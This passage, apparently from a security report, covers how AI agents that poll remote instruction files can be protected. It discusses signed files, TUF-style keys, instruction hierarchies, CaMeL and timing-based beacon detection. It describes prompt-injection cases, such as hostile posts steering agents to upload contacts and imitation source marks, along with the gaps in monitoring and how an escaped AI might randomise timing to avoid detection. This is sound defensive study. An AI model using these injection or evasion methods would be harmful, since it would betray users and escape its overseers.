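| Author | Whose key signed the instruction | Anyone who controls the server can give orders |
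| Integrity | Whether the text is exactly what the author signed | Someone adds a line on the way |
| Freshness | Whether the instruction is still current | An order the author withdrew comes back |
| Intended recipient | Which agent or group the author meant | An order for a test machine runs on a live one |
| Scope | Which actions the author meant to permit | An order to read posts ends in the agent sending files |

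A valid signature establishes only who the author is and that the text has not changed since it was signed. Strictly, it identifies a key rather than a person. The author has to write the other three parts into the file before signing it, and they only help if the agent's software checks them.

### Checking a signed instruction file

The owner first pins the author's public key by storing it on the machine in advance. If the agent downloaded the key from the same server as the file, an intruder could replace both. The owner also stores the agent's name, the highest version number accepted so far and the actions this author may order, where the agent can't change them.

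Ordinary software, not the language model, then handles each poll:

1. Download the file and its signature, stopping at a fixed size.
2. Check the signature against the pinned key. If it fails, refuse the file.
3. Compare the recipient named in the file with the agent's own name or group. Refuse a file meant for someone else.
4. Compare the version number with the highest one accepted so far. Refuse a lower number, and accept an equal one only if the file is identical.
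5. Compare the expiry time with the clock. Refuse an expired file.
6. Compare the actions the file permits with the owner's list. Refuse the file if it goes beyond that list.
7. Save the version number, pass the instructions to the agent and block any tool call outside the file's permitted actions.

Suppose a file names a recipient, a version number, an expiry time and a set of actions. The software accepts it only if the signature is valid, the recipient is this agent, the version number is no lower than that of the last accepted version, the expiry time has not been reached, and every action is on the owner's list of permitted actions.

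The size limit in step 1 guards against the endless data attack listed in *TUF*, PyCon US's summary of a conference talk. The signature check comes next because, until it succeeds, an attacker could have written every field in the file.

After a refusal, the agent can keep using the last accepted file until that file expires. It should then stop and alert the owner. It must never fall back on an unsigned copy, because an attacker could then get past all seven steps by deleting the signature.

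### Four attacks on a heartbeat file

Suppose a forum's owner signs a heartbeat file at 09:00 each day. Today's file, version 12, lists the forum's member agents as recipients, permits them to read the feed and post replies, and expires after 24 hours. One of those agents polls every 30 minutes and has already accepted version 12.

If an intruder on the web server adds a line telling agents to upload their contacts, the signature no longer matches the text, so step 2 fails. Every agent that polls would report the same failure within half an hour, which should alert the forum's owner to the intrusion.

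The intruder then tries version 9, an old, genuinely signed file that directs agents to a page the owner no longer controls. The agent rejects it at step 4 because 9 is lower than its saved version number, 12. A newly installed agent has no saved version number, so it depends on the expiry check in step 5, as does an agent on a machine just restored from an old backup.

It is harder to stop an intruder from withholding an update. If the owner finds a mistake in version 12 at noon and publishes version 13, the intruder can keep serving version 12. Version 12 passes every check until it expires at 09:00 the next morning, so the agent may follow a withdrawn file for 21 hours. A one-hour expiry time would limit the delay to an hour, but the owner would have to sign a new file 24 times a day, and an outage of more than an hour could stop every agent. The expiry check also relies on the machine's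 clock, so an attacker who can set the clock back can prolong the attack.

If someone steals the signing key, steps 2 to 5 give no protection, because the thief can write valid fields. Step 6 still limits the thief to actions the forum's owner could have ordered. Here that means reading the feed and posting replies, so the thief could fill the forum with spam but couldn't collect anyone's contacts.

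### Separate keys for separate jobs

Software updaters faced freeze and rollback attacks long before agents did. In *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) call the withholding of updates a freeze attack. Their design, The Update Framework (TUF), prevents rollback attacks, in which an attacker sends an old version, by refusing files older than the last version seen. It also deals with stolen keys, which the updaters they examined handled badly.

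One example from Samuel and colleagues is an August 2008 intrusion at Red Hat, a Linux distributor. The attacker got the company's system to sign malicious versions of OpenSSH, a remote-login program. Red Hat believed the attacker never obtained the signing key, since that required physical access to special hardware. The signatures were still valid, and Red Hat had no secure way to make customers' machines distrust them. Samuel and colleagues therefore treat the power to get files signed as equivalent to holding the key. A forum that automatically signed whatever text its website produced would have the same weakness.

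TUF gives different keys to four roles. The root role lists every role's keys. The targets role lists the genuine files and their hashes (short values that change if the file does). The release role records which versions belong together, so an attacker can't combine files from different dates. The timestamp role frequently signs a short-lived statement identifying the latest release.

This division eases the forum owner's problem with expiry times. The key that approves instructions can stay offline until the text changes, while a server uses the timestamp key to sign a fresh statement every hour. Samuel and colleagues work out what a thief could do with each set of keys, assuming the thief can also answer the client's requests:

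| Stolen keys | Can the thief supply malicious files? | Can the thief withhold updates? |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | No | Yes, until a file signed by another role expires |
| Release | No | No |
| Targets | No | No |
| Timestamp and release | No, but the thief can mix files from different dates | Yes, until the targets or root file expires |
| Timestamp, release and targets | Yes | Yes, until the root file expires |
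| Root | Yes | Yes |

The separation in the table is weaker if a publisher keeps the timestamp and release keys on one automated server. An attacker who controls that server needs only the targets key to send malicious files.

A threshold makes the important keys harder to misuse. In a (t, n) scheme, a file needs signatures from at least t of n keys. If each of three keys has an independent 5% chance of being stolen in a year, a publisher relying on one of them runs a 5% risk. Requiring two of the three for every file lowers the risk to 3(0.05)² − 2(0.05)³, or about 0.7%. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody can measure the chance of theft well, and the benefit disappears if all the keys are on one laptop. Samuel and colleagues suggest requiring two signatures for the root and targets roles even in small projects.

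If a key is stolen, the root role signs a new list without it. The root role's own keys can stay locked away because the root file rarely changes and may remain valid for years.

### Signed skills in 2026

Some publishers have begun signing instructions for agents. NVIDIA, for example, publishes skills for using its software and signs every file in each skill's directory. After downloading a skill, developers can check its signature with NVIDIA's root certificate. A valid signature shows that NVIDIA published the skill and that nobody has altered it since. The signature alone doesn't show that the copy is the latest version.

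Other publishers have been slower. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, recommends author signatures and version pinning, which means staying on a chosen version instead of automatically taking the newest. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) still lists a signing protocol for skill registries as future work.

An account on Moltbook raised this problem within days of the site's launch. In a post from 30 January, reproduced in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), the account used the title to describe skill.md as "an unsigned binary". It asked for verified authors and a record of who had written, audited and vouched for each skill.

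### When the text reaches the model

The software verifies signatures before the model reads anything, then puts the signed instructions, the owner's request and strangers' posts into one sequence of tokens. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, calls combining trusted and untrusted text in this way the "original sin" behind prompt injection. The signature doesn't constrain what the model does with that sequence.

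Software usually marks each part of the sequence with its source, such as the user or a tool, but these marks can be faked. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) cites an attack called ChatInject, in which text returned by a tool imitates the marks of a more trusted source. Models are trained to give text with such marks more weight, so the surrounding software has to neutralise imitation marks in posts and emails before the model reads them.

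*A2AS* (2025) proposes attaching to each prompt a hash of details such as its origin and content. Software checks the hash before the model processes the prompt, and can reject the prompt if the check fails. The hash is evidence of origin only if computing it requires a secret, because otherwise an attacker could compute a correct hash for hostile text.

### Training models to rank sources

Developers can also train a model to prioritize instructions by source. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) ranked the application developer's system message first, then the user's messages, then tool outputs. They used examples to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow lower-ranked instructions that were consistent with higher-ranked ones, and to answer as if it had never seen any that conflicted with them.

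Resistance improved by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of training. The model became worse at handling some harmless requests that looked like attacks. Wallace and colleagues warned that it was probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's more recent version, which ranks system messages first, then messages from the developer, the user and tools. Each training task has a simple rule, such as never revealing a PIN, that a short program can check, so the training software doesn't need to judge subtle cases. An attacker model writes lower-ranked messages meant to make the model being trained break the rule, and revises them when they fail. The researchers used these tasks to train GPT-5-Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models.

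| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average resistance across 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Resistance on OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test | 44% | 100% |
| Resistance on CyberSecEval 2, a public test | 88% | 91% |
| Tasks in which human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Chat comparisons won against o1, an older OpenAI model | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

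The 100% result comes from a fixed set of attacks. The human attackers, 127 paid workers, could revise their attempts and share a bounty, usually $510, for breaking a particular kind of task. Their results better show what a determined attacker can do, although they attacked the simple training tasks and not a working agent with email access. Their success rate fell to 7.1% when a second copy of the trained model checked the answers for violations.

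Some of the loss in usefulness depends on the choice of training tasks. A version trained without the tasks that penalise needless refusals had slightly higher average resistance, at 95.7%, but its helpfulness score on safety tests was 61.3%, compared with 77.3% for the version trained with them.

If some of the responses that the higher-ranked instructions allow also satisfy the next instruction down, the model must choose from those. If none do, it ignores the lower-ranked instruction.

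This rule leaves a gap for polling agents. Suppose the owner says only "check the forum and tell me what's new", and a post says "open this link". Nothing the owner said forbids opening links, so the rule allows the agent to obey the post. An owner would do better to say that posts are material to summarise and that the agent must not follow instructions in them.

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues trained their model to ignore every instruction it found while browsing. A model that did this strictly would ignore a legitimate heartbeat file fetched from a website. To give the file the right rank, the software should check its signature first and then load the text as a trusted message. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains models to follow a five-level hierarchy, which might allow a verified file to rank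 below the owner and above a stranger's post.

### CaMeL and separation outside the model

Ranking makes a model less likely to obey a stranger, but an attacker can keep trying until something works. In 2023, Willison proposed a different approach that uses two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The privileged model can pass the quarantined model's answers to a tool without reading them.

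Researchers at Google DeepMind found a flaw in this arrangement. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. When the quarantined model reads the notes to find the address, a hostile line in them could make it return an attacker's address instead. The privileged model would then carry out its original plan with the altered data and send the document to the attacker.

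DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, addresses this flaw by tracking where data came from:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program, written in a restricted form of the Python language.
2. A special interpreter runs the program and calls the quarantined model whenever it needs information from untrusted text.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and who may read it. A value derived from untrusted text keeps an untrusted label.
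4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy.

In Bob's case, the address is labeled untrusted because it came from the notes. If the address matches a known contact, the policy can allow the email. Otherwise, the agent asks the user. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares this with a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach. If the sandbox permits email, a misled agent can still send confidential data in a plausible message. CaMeL can block that email based on where its contents or recipient came from.

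The DeepMind paper claims that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, but also states that prompt injection remains a problem. Someone has to write and maintain the policies, and users who see too many approval requests may start approving them all. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that features inherited from Python make it hard to prove where information can flow. In January 2026, about ten months after the proposal, Willison wrote that he still hadn't seen a convincing implementation.

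CaMeL also can't carry out an instruction to fetch a file and follow it. Behuve Research's *Capability-Based Data Flow Enforcement Against Prompt Injection* describes the same difficulty with email, because the planning model never reads the message and so can't plan the tasks requested in it. This limitation follows from the design, and it is the right result for an unsigned file.

A signed file could avoid the problem. Once ordinary software has verified the signature on version 12 of the forum's heartbeat file, it can give the text to the privileged model as part of the owner's request. The privileged model then plans to fetch the feed, have the quarantined model summarise it, and send the summary to the owner. Because posts never reach the privileged model, a hostile post could still distort the summary but couldn't add a step that uploads the owner's contacts.

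Designs like this limit what an agent can do. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers who stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks and consider the loss of usefulness a worthwhile trade. The loss is probably smaller for a heartbeat than for a general assistant, because the owner already knows which routine checks the agent should make.

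### Permissions that can only shrink

An agent often turns one instruction into several prompts. If told to analyse quarterly sales, for example, it may write a prompt to search a particular report. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) proposes signing each of these prompts and linking it to the one it came from.

Each prompt carries lists of permitted and forbidden resources. A new prompt may use a resource only if its parent, the tool and the organisation all permit it, and a ban by any of them applies to every later prompt. If A₀ is the original set of permissions and A₁, A₂, … are the sets for successive prompts, then A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ …, so no prompt can add permissions, however the agent words its requests. For example, if the owner's order to analyse sales forbids access to passwords, no later prompt can grant it.

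The system also numbers each state of the agent's memory and rejects any request with an old number, so an attacker can't reuse an earlier signed request. Each entry in the memory record includes a hash of the previous entry, so later tampering is detectable.

The signatures are limited evidence of authorship, because the agent signs the prompts it writes. If a hostile post leads the agent to write a harmful prompt, the agent's signature on it is still valid. The memory record would also contain the post as the genuine result of an authorised tool call. The inherited permissions provide most of the protection, but they can't stop a harmful action that the original order permitted.

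Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system detected every attack in six categories without false alarms. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, whose platform the system runs on, so an independent test would be more convincing.

Some AI companies already sign part of their models' output. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic signs Claude's reasoning so that its API can verify the text when a developer sends it back. Google does something similar for Gemini and also signs its requests to use tools. These signatures show that the model produced the output, but not who wrote the instruction behind it.

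### Dishonest signers and unsigned posts

A reasonable objection to signing is that it only moves trust from the server to the signer. A dishonest forum owner can validly sign a hostile order, and so can anyone who buys the forum along with its signing key.

The objection is correct about signatures, but the user doesn't have to rely on the signer alone. Step 6 limits the signer to a list that the user controls. The user's company could also require a second signature from its own reviewer before agents accept a new version, as TUF divides responsibility between roles. A dishonest forum owner would then have to deceive the reviewer as well. This review would delay new versions, and it would add no protection if the reviewer approved every version without reading it.

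Signing also makes it harder for a dishonest author to deny responsibility. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) considers an insider who publishes a malicious skill in a system that checks each skill against a signed list of its capabilities. The insider has to declare the harmful capabilities and sign the list, which gives investigators clear evidence after an attack. The signed list may not prevent the attack, however, because a broad entry such as "read files and send messages" could describe either a useful assistant or a skill that steals data.

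A second objection is that an agent following a signed instruction to read the feed still reads unsigned text. Irregular makes this point about signed skills and plugins, which can all be genuine while the agent reads hostile posts. Requiring signed posts wouldn't solve this, since a stranger can sign a hostile post too.

Relaxing other checks because an instruction file has a valid signature could make an agent less safe. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes that a person approve every irreversible action by an unverified skill. A verified skill would need approval only for irreversible actions outside its declared permissions. This reduces approval requests, but if a verified skill reads a public feed and is permitted to send email, a hostile post could cause it to send an email without approval. Permission to skip approval should therefore depend on what the agent has read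 as well as on who signed the skill.

Even with that rule, a stranger can influence any choice that the signed order leaves open. For example, version 12 of the heartbeat file permits the agent to reply on the forum, so a hostile post may lead it to publish a misleading reply.

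## What timing can and cannot reveal

Few instruction files carry signatures yet, so a defender often has to start with a log of which machine contacted which endpoint, and when. Security teams have long searched such logs for regular contact, on the following reasoning:

1. Malware checks in with its server regularly.
2. Other software on the network doesn't.
3. Regular contact therefore suggests malware.

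Some published methods rely on this argument. *Network Security Modeling using NetFlow Data* (2021), which describes ways to detect botnets, treats periodic gaps between connections as a sign of a beacon and random gaps as a sign of no beacon. *Command & Control* (2014), a review of malware channels, advises defenders to learn what normal traffic looks like and then watch for anomalies, including periodic beaconing.

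The second premise was never strictly true. Hu, Jang and colleagues (2016) point out in *BAYWATCH* that legitimate applications also contact servers regularly, for example to check for updates. The argument could still work if a defender listed the exceptions, since many companies run the same few update services.

Agents make a list of exceptions much harder to keep. OpenClaw's default heartbeat runs the model every 30 minutes, and an idle GitHub runner sends a new request about every 50 seconds. Owners choose their own intervals and can add any website to an agent's checklist, so the exceptions differ from one laptop to the next. On a network with many agents, a search for regular contact will mostly find agents.

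### Measuring how much the gaps vary

Suppose a laptop contacts a model provider five times, with gaps of 1,800, 1,803, 1,798 and 1,801 seconds. The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. Here the mean is 1,800.5 seconds and the standard deviation is about 1.8, so the CV is about 0.001. A program that made contact at completely random moments would have a CV of about 1. The laptop's gaps come from an ordinary 30-minute heartbeat, but a rule that treated a low CV as a sign of malware would flag it.

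One unusual gap can change the CV greatly. If the laptop then sleeps for eight hours, the next gap is 28,800 seconds and the CV jumps to about 1.5, although the timer is the same. The median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance between each gap and the median gap, is less sensitive to such gaps. In this example, it rises only from 1.5 to 2 seconds.

RITA (Real Intelligence Threat Analytics), an open-source tool from the security company Active Countermeasures, uses the spread of the gaps and their skewness. Active Countermeasures' *Malware of the Day* describes skewness as a measure of how symmetrical a histogram is. One common version uses quartiles:

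skewness = (Q₁ + Q₃ − 2Q₂) / (Q₃ − Q₁)

A quarter of the gaps are shorter than Q₁, half are shorter than Q₂ and three quarters are shorter than Q₃. A timer with small random delays gives a skewness near zero. Web browsing tends to produce many short gaps and a few long ones, which gives a positive skewness.

In a training exercise from Active Countermeasures, RITA detected a 30-minute timer despite a long interruption. One machine in the sample traffic contacted the same address 25 times, and the most common gap was 1,800 seconds, which occurred 19 times. At least one gap lasted more than 11 hours, yet RITA calculated a spread of zero and gave the pair a score of 0.833 out of 1. These figures don't show whether the timer belonged to malware, an update checker or an agent's heartbeat.

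Jitter doesn't necessarily hide a timer, because the program varies each wait around a fixed value and the gaps between connections can still cluster near it. In an example from Active Countermeasures' *Detecting Beacons With Jitter*, about 1,500 gaps lasted 18 seconds, 1,200 lasted 17 and 1,100 lasted 19. A legitimate agent's gaps can cluster in the same way when a busy machine delays some checks by a few seconds.

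RITA also uses evidence other than timing. Its version 5 settings, listed in pkg.go.dev's *config* (2024), give separate weights to timing, data size, duration and histogram shape. RITA can then raise or lower a score based on how common the destination is on the network and when a machine first contacted it. These adjustments should reduce alerts about a model provider that half the company uses, but they would probably also lower the score of malware like SesameOp, which contacted such a provider.

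### Searching for a repeating pattern

Some programs follow a pattern without leaving equal gaps. An agent might check one service every 30 minutes and another every two hours, with both sets of requests going through the same proxy. Fourier analysis can pick out several rhythms at once. Five of BAYWATCH's researchers explain one such method in a patent. Hu, Jang and colleagues (2017), in *Detection of Beaconing Behavior in Network Traffic*, set out these steps:

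1. List the contact times for each pair of source and destination, leaving out pairs already known to be safe.
2. Turn each list into a series that shows whether there was contact in each second of a day. Make coarser versions that cover weeks or months.
3. Apply a discrete Fourier transform, which measures how strongly each frequency appears in the series.
4. Shuffle the series at random and apply the transform again. Shuffling keeps the number of contacts but destroys their rhythm, so the strongest frequency that remains shows how much apparent rhythm chance can produce. Keep only the original frequencies that are stronger.
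5. Check the remaining candidates by autocorrelation, which compares the series with a shifted copy of itself.
6. Rank the results using other evidence, such as the destination's popularity and the make-up of its domain name.

For a series x with N entries and a shift of τ steps, the autocorrelation in step 5 is:

ACF(τ) = (1/N) Σ x(n) · x(n + τ)

If an analyst records a half-hour heartbeat minute by minute, the series has a 1 in every thirtieth place and 0s elsewhere. A copy of the series shifted by 30 places correlates strongly with the original because the 1s line up, while a shift of 17 places lines each 1 up with a 0.

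BAYWATCH applied an eight-step filter to more than 30 billion web proxy records, collected over five months from more than 130,000 devices at one company. Hu and colleagues report that it reliably exposed malicious beaconing. This is strong evidence that the method can work on a large network, but the data are about a decade older than today's agents. The filter also had to remove legitimate software that made regular contact, so its success doesn't show that timing alone separated malicious traffic from legitimate traffic.

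*Detection of Early-Stage Enterprise Infection by Mining Large-Scale Log Data* (2014) makes a histogram of the gaps between one machine's connections to a domain and measures how far it is from the histogram of a perfectly periodic connection. On simulated attacks, the full system had a true detection rate of 98.33% and a false detection rate of 1.67%, and it missed 6.25% of what it should have found.

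The first two figures add up to 100%, so they are probably the shares of the system's detections that were right and wrong. If so, they don't show how often it flagged innocent software. The system also used other evidence, such as whether several machines contacted the same rare domain. *Detection of Early-Stage Enterprise Infection by Mining Large-Scale Log Data* also describes a second test, on 38 terabytes of logs from a real company. The researchers had no complete record of which connections were malicious, so they had to check the results by hand with the company's security staff.

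### Elastic's model and its exemptions

Elastic, which sells software for searching and analysing logs, wanted a method that would run quickly on a large company's data. For each program on each machine, its model divides a six-hour period into equal slots and counts the connections in each slot. This takes less computation than measuring every gap between connections.

For frequent polling, the model counts the connections in each time slot and divides the variance of the counts by their mean to get the relative variance. If connections occur independently and at a constant average rate, the counts follow a Poisson distribution and the relative variance is 1. A program that polls every ten seconds makes nearly the same number of connections in each slot, so its relative variance is close to 0. For slower polling, which leaves many slots empty, the model uses autocorrelation.

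The model gives a program one point for regular timing, one for sending similar amounts of data each time, and one for receiving similar amounts. A quiet agent could plausibly score all three points, since a heartbeat that finds nothing new may send much the same prompt and receive the same short reply every half hour.

Elastic tested the model on Koadic, a remote-control toolkit, on the malware Emotet, and on logs of activity by Nobelium, the group behind the 2020 SolarWinds compromise. The model flagged the malicious process in all three cases. It caught Emotet, despite infrequent and very irregular check-ins, because the malware sent similar amounts of data each time. Elastic also ran the model for three weeks on an internal system that collected logs from about 2,000 machines, to see how far it would narrow an analyst's search.

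Elastic uses "beaconing" for any regular contact and calls it "neither good nor evil". The company presents its beaconing model as a way to narrow a threat hunt and warns against using the model alone to detect malware. According to Elastic's *Network Beaconing*, the model runs every hour and excludes some common applications by default.

Elastic also supplies an alert rule, *Statistical Model Detected C2 Beaconing Activity*, that uses the model's results. The rule exempts 38 process names, including those of Outlook, Teams and PowerPoint. It had 34 exemptions when Elastic updated it in January 2024, and Elastic has since added one of its own data collectors and three Linux package managers. The list contains no well-known AI agent, so a company that uses agents would have to add them.

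Exempting a program by name can hide too much. One exempt name is "java", which covers every Java program that runs under it. An agent written in Python may appear in the log as "python", and exempting that name would hide all other Python programs. The list also includes the Windows process that Elastic's model flagged in the Nobelium logs. A safer exemption would also specify the program's file path, its publisher's signature and the endpoint it should contact.

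Elastic rates the alert as low severity, with a risk score of 21. It gives the same rating to a stricter companion rule, *Statistical Model Detected C2 Beaconing Activity with High Confidence*. These ratings seem sensible because legitimate software can easily trigger these alerts.

### Tests on agents in 2026

*When Agents Look Like Beacons* (2026) tested RITA on agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Its eleven traffic profiles included several MCP agents and two imitations of malware, and all eleven received a RITA score of 0.0. The malware profiles ran for only 60 seconds at a time and produced fewer than 12 connection records each. The paper acknowledges that RITA reports zero when it has too few connections to calculate its statistics.

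The paper attributes the agents' zeros to their irregular timing and calls the result a genuine detection gap. That explanation fits poorly with one agent profile, which the paper describes as highly periodic. A low score is also the correct result for a legitimate agent. Because the imitation malware also scored zero, the test can't show whether RITA would distinguish the malware from an agent over a longer period.

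*Whetstones* (2026) found a much clearer difference, but it measured the gaps between events that a process caused on a machine and didn't examine network connections. Benign processes had a median CV of 2.284, with 95% above 1.509, while an experimental malware agent had a CV of 0.31. The paper argues that such malware has to act at regular intervals to do its work. Legitimate agents run scheduled checks too, so the result may depend on how many such agents were among the benign processes.

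Measured regularity also depends on which events the analyst counts. Suppose an agent wakes every half hour and causes 20 events, one second apart. The gaps between all events have a CV of about 4.3, because most last one second and a few last nearly half an hour. The gaps between wake-ups have a CV near 0.001. The same agent could therefore look like malware in a connection log and like ordinary software in a process log, so a defender shouldn't apply a threshold from one kind of log to the other.

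Experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that have escaped human control, had little confidence in timing as evidence. The study rates timing as the least reliable primary signal of the three kinds of evidence it considers, because an advanced AI could easily imitate or randomise it. It calls these ratings working assessments that researchers should revise as evidence accumulates.

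Canale and Soulis argue that every agent has a behavioural twin. Their scanner saw an intermittent agent in only about one scan in three, and they leave a timing baseline for real agents to future work. None of these studies measures how often a timing test flags ordinary agents on a working network, which is the figure a defender most needs.

### Why most alerts are wrong

Suppose a company has 10,000 polling programs and 5 of them are hostile. Before any test, a program chosen at random has a 0.05% chance of being hostile. A timing test flags 95% of the hostile programs and 2% of the benign ones, which gives an average of 4.75 correct alerts and 199.9 false ones. The share of alerts that are right is:

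4.75 / (4.75 + 199.9) ≈ 2.3%

If most of the benign programs are agents on timers, and the test flags 90% of benign programs, there are still 4.75 correct alerts but now 8,995.5 false ones.

| | Test flags 2% of benign programs | Test flags 90% of benign programs |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile programs flagged | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| Benign programs flagged | 199.9 | 8,995.5 |
| Chance that a flagged program is hostile | 2.3% | 0.053% |
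| Chance that an unflagged program is hostile | 0.0026% | 0.025% |

An alert multiplies the odds that a program is hostile by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. With a 95% detection rate and a 2% false-alarm rate, this ratio is 0.95/0.02, or 47.5. With a 90% false-alarm rate, it is only about 1.06, so an alert barely changes the odds.

The first test is still useful for narrowing a search, even though about 98% of its alerts are wrong. An analyst who checks about 205 flagged programs instead of all 10,000 can expect to find 95% of the hostile ones. With the second test, the analyst would have to check about 9,000. For half of the alerts to be right, the test could flag only about one in 2,100 benign programs (0.05%).

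Real systems can do much worse than the first example. *immUNITY* (2026) tested NetBeacon, a classifier that runs on a network switch, against several kinds of attack. NetBeacon found every Slowloris attack, in which an attacker ties up a web server with slow connections, but as few as 0.001% of the sources it flagged were attackers. Despite its name, NetBeacon doesn't test for regular check-ins, so the result illustrates the effect of false alarms, not how well timing works.

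Repeated alerts about the same program add little evidence that it is hostile. Elastic's model runs every hour, and if it flags a harmless heartbeat at noon, it will probably flag it again at one o'clock because the timer hasn't changed. An analyst shouldn't count 24 such alerts as 24 separate pieces of evidence.

### How much the gaps can reveal

Collecting more data can improve a timing test only if hostile and benign programs have different timing. Let P be the distribution of gaps for benign programs and Q the distribution for hostile ones. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how much they differ:

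D = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

The sum covers every possible gap x. D is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For any test that uses n independent gaps:

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ √(nD/2)

This limit follows from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory. A test flags a chosen set of gap sequences, so the difference between the rates at which it flags hostile and benign programs can't exceed the largest difference in probability between the two kinds of program for any set of sequences. Pinsker's inequality limits that difference to the square root of half the divergence. When the gaps are independent, their divergences add, so a sequence of n gaps has a divergence of nD.

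A half-hour timer produces 48 gaps a day. If D is 0.01, the limit after one day is √0.24, or about 0.49. No test that flags 2% of benign programs could therefore detect more than 51% of hostile ones. D would be 0.01, for example, if both kinds of program had normally distributed gaps with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, and their average gaps differed by about 1.4 seconds.

The test in the earlier example detected 95% of hostile programs and flagged 2% of benign ones, a difference of 0.93. With D at 0.01, the limit rules out such a test until there are 173 gaps, which takes more than three and a half days. The test may still be impossible then, because the formula gives only an upper limit. After 200 gaps the limit reaches 1 and no longer rules out any test.

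If D is zero, the limit stays at zero however much data the defender collects, and even the best possible test would flag hostile and benign programs at the same rate. D is zero when an approved agent fetches a hostile message from Moltbook, because the agent used the same timer to fetch harmless ones. The genuine GitHub runner that the Shai-Hulud worm installed is nearly as hard to distinguish by timing. Its idle rhythm comes largely from GitHub's 50-second limit on each request, so its polls should look much like those of any other runner.

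The formula assumes that the gaps are independent, which isn't always true. Claude Code's runner, for example, waits longer after each successive failure. A defender would then have to compare whole sequences, which could differ even if the individual gaps had the same distribution. Estimating D also requires a good sample of hostile traffic, which few companies have. So the limit is more useful for ruling out exaggerated claims than for predicting how well a particular product will work.

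### Open connections and short observation periods

Interval tests need several connections to compare. If an agent holds a stream open, the log may show a single connection lasting hours, with no intervals to measure. Active Countermeasures lists long-connection detection as a separate feature of RITA. But long duration, like regularity, is not enough to identify hostile traffic, because legitimate products such as Claude Code's Remote Control also use streaming connections. HTTP also lets a program send many requests over one connection, so a connection log may not show individual polls that a decrypting proxy would record.

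Timing analysis also needs a long enough observation period. Over six hours, an agent with a half-hour heartbeat makes about 12 contacts, while an agent that visits a site every four hours makes one or two. Two contacts give only one gap, which can't show a repeating pattern. Active Countermeasures notes that doubling the interval halves the number of samples. A tool that reports nothing after a short period may not have had enough data, as the 60-second MCP test showed.

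Watching for longer helps detect slow polling. The method patented by Hu and colleagues reduces the precision of the timestamps so that software can analyse weeks or months of traffic without too much computation. But over a month, a laptop may restart and travel, and its owner may change the agent's settings, so the log can mix several polling schedules. Many companies also reassign network addresses, so one address may represent two laptops. Defenders can avoid some of these problems by running a short analysis for frequent polling and a long one for slow polling, and by identifying machines by something more permanent than a network address.

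### Finding unknown pollers and changed schedules

A timing test is a good way to find programs that nobody recorded. The defender runs it across the network, compares the results with the company's list of approved programs, machines and endpoints, and looks for the owner of anything not on the list. The dental clinic botnet, whose machines checked in every five seconds, would have stood out among the unlisted results. Timing also helps show when the contact began, so the analyst can look for software installed on the machine just before then.

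Some of the remaining programs deserve attention first. *Detection of Early-Stage Enterprise Infection* treats a rare domain as more suspicious if several machines contact it, because one attacker may have infected them all. With agents, a common innocent explanation is that one employee recommended a tool to the rest of the team. The analyst can check this quickly by asking the machines' users.

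Timing can also help check whether an approved agent is following its declared schedule. The company records how often and during which hours the agent should poll, then looks for departures. An agent that polls every half hour as declared no longer triggers an alert just for being regular. If its owner limits heartbeats to between 08:00 and 20:00, the log should contain about 24 a day, and 48 would need an explanation.

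| Departure | Common explanation | What to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The agent polls twice as often | The owner shortened the interval | A second copy is using the agent's account |
| It polls at night | The machine's clock or time zone changed | Someone else changed its settings |
| It stops polling | The machine is asleep or offline | Someone stopped or replaced the program |
| Many agents change interval together | A software update | Someone changed a remote instruction file |

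A change in how often an agent polls can reveal that its instructions have changed. When Moltbook shortened its interval in February, a defender who had recorded the original four hours would have noticed an agent fetching the file more often and known to check what else had changed on the site. In this case the change was harmless.

A declared schedule needs some tolerance, because OpenClaw skips some heartbeats and a Claude Code runner varies its polling. For OpenClaw, declaring a maximum rate and permitted hours makes more sense than declaring exact times. Extra heartbeats are then usually stronger evidence of a change than missing ones, because a sleeping laptop or a busy agent can easily cause a gap. Like the record of approvals, the schedule should be stored where the agent can't edit it.

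A schedule check detects a hostile instruction only if the instruction affects when the agent makes contact, so it would miss an edit to Moltbook's file that did not change how often the agent makes contact.

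## Signals from the process, the account and what happens after a poll

A schedule check can't detect a hostile post that an approved agent fetches on time. The machine and the provider hold other evidence: which program made the request, which account it used and what the program did after the reply arrived. Much of this evidence is more useful for detecting agents than for detecting hostile instructions, and the best-documented test measured only agent detection.

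### The behavioural-twin argument

Canale and Soulis describe everything an observer can record about a running program p as a pair:

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

Here β(p) is the program's behaviour, which includes the processes it starts, the files it touches, and the number, timing and size of its connections. Its identity, ι(p), is any text that names the software or the remote service, such as a publisher, an install path or a host name. The name of a generic component such as python.exe counts as behaviour because it shows what kind of program is running but not which product.

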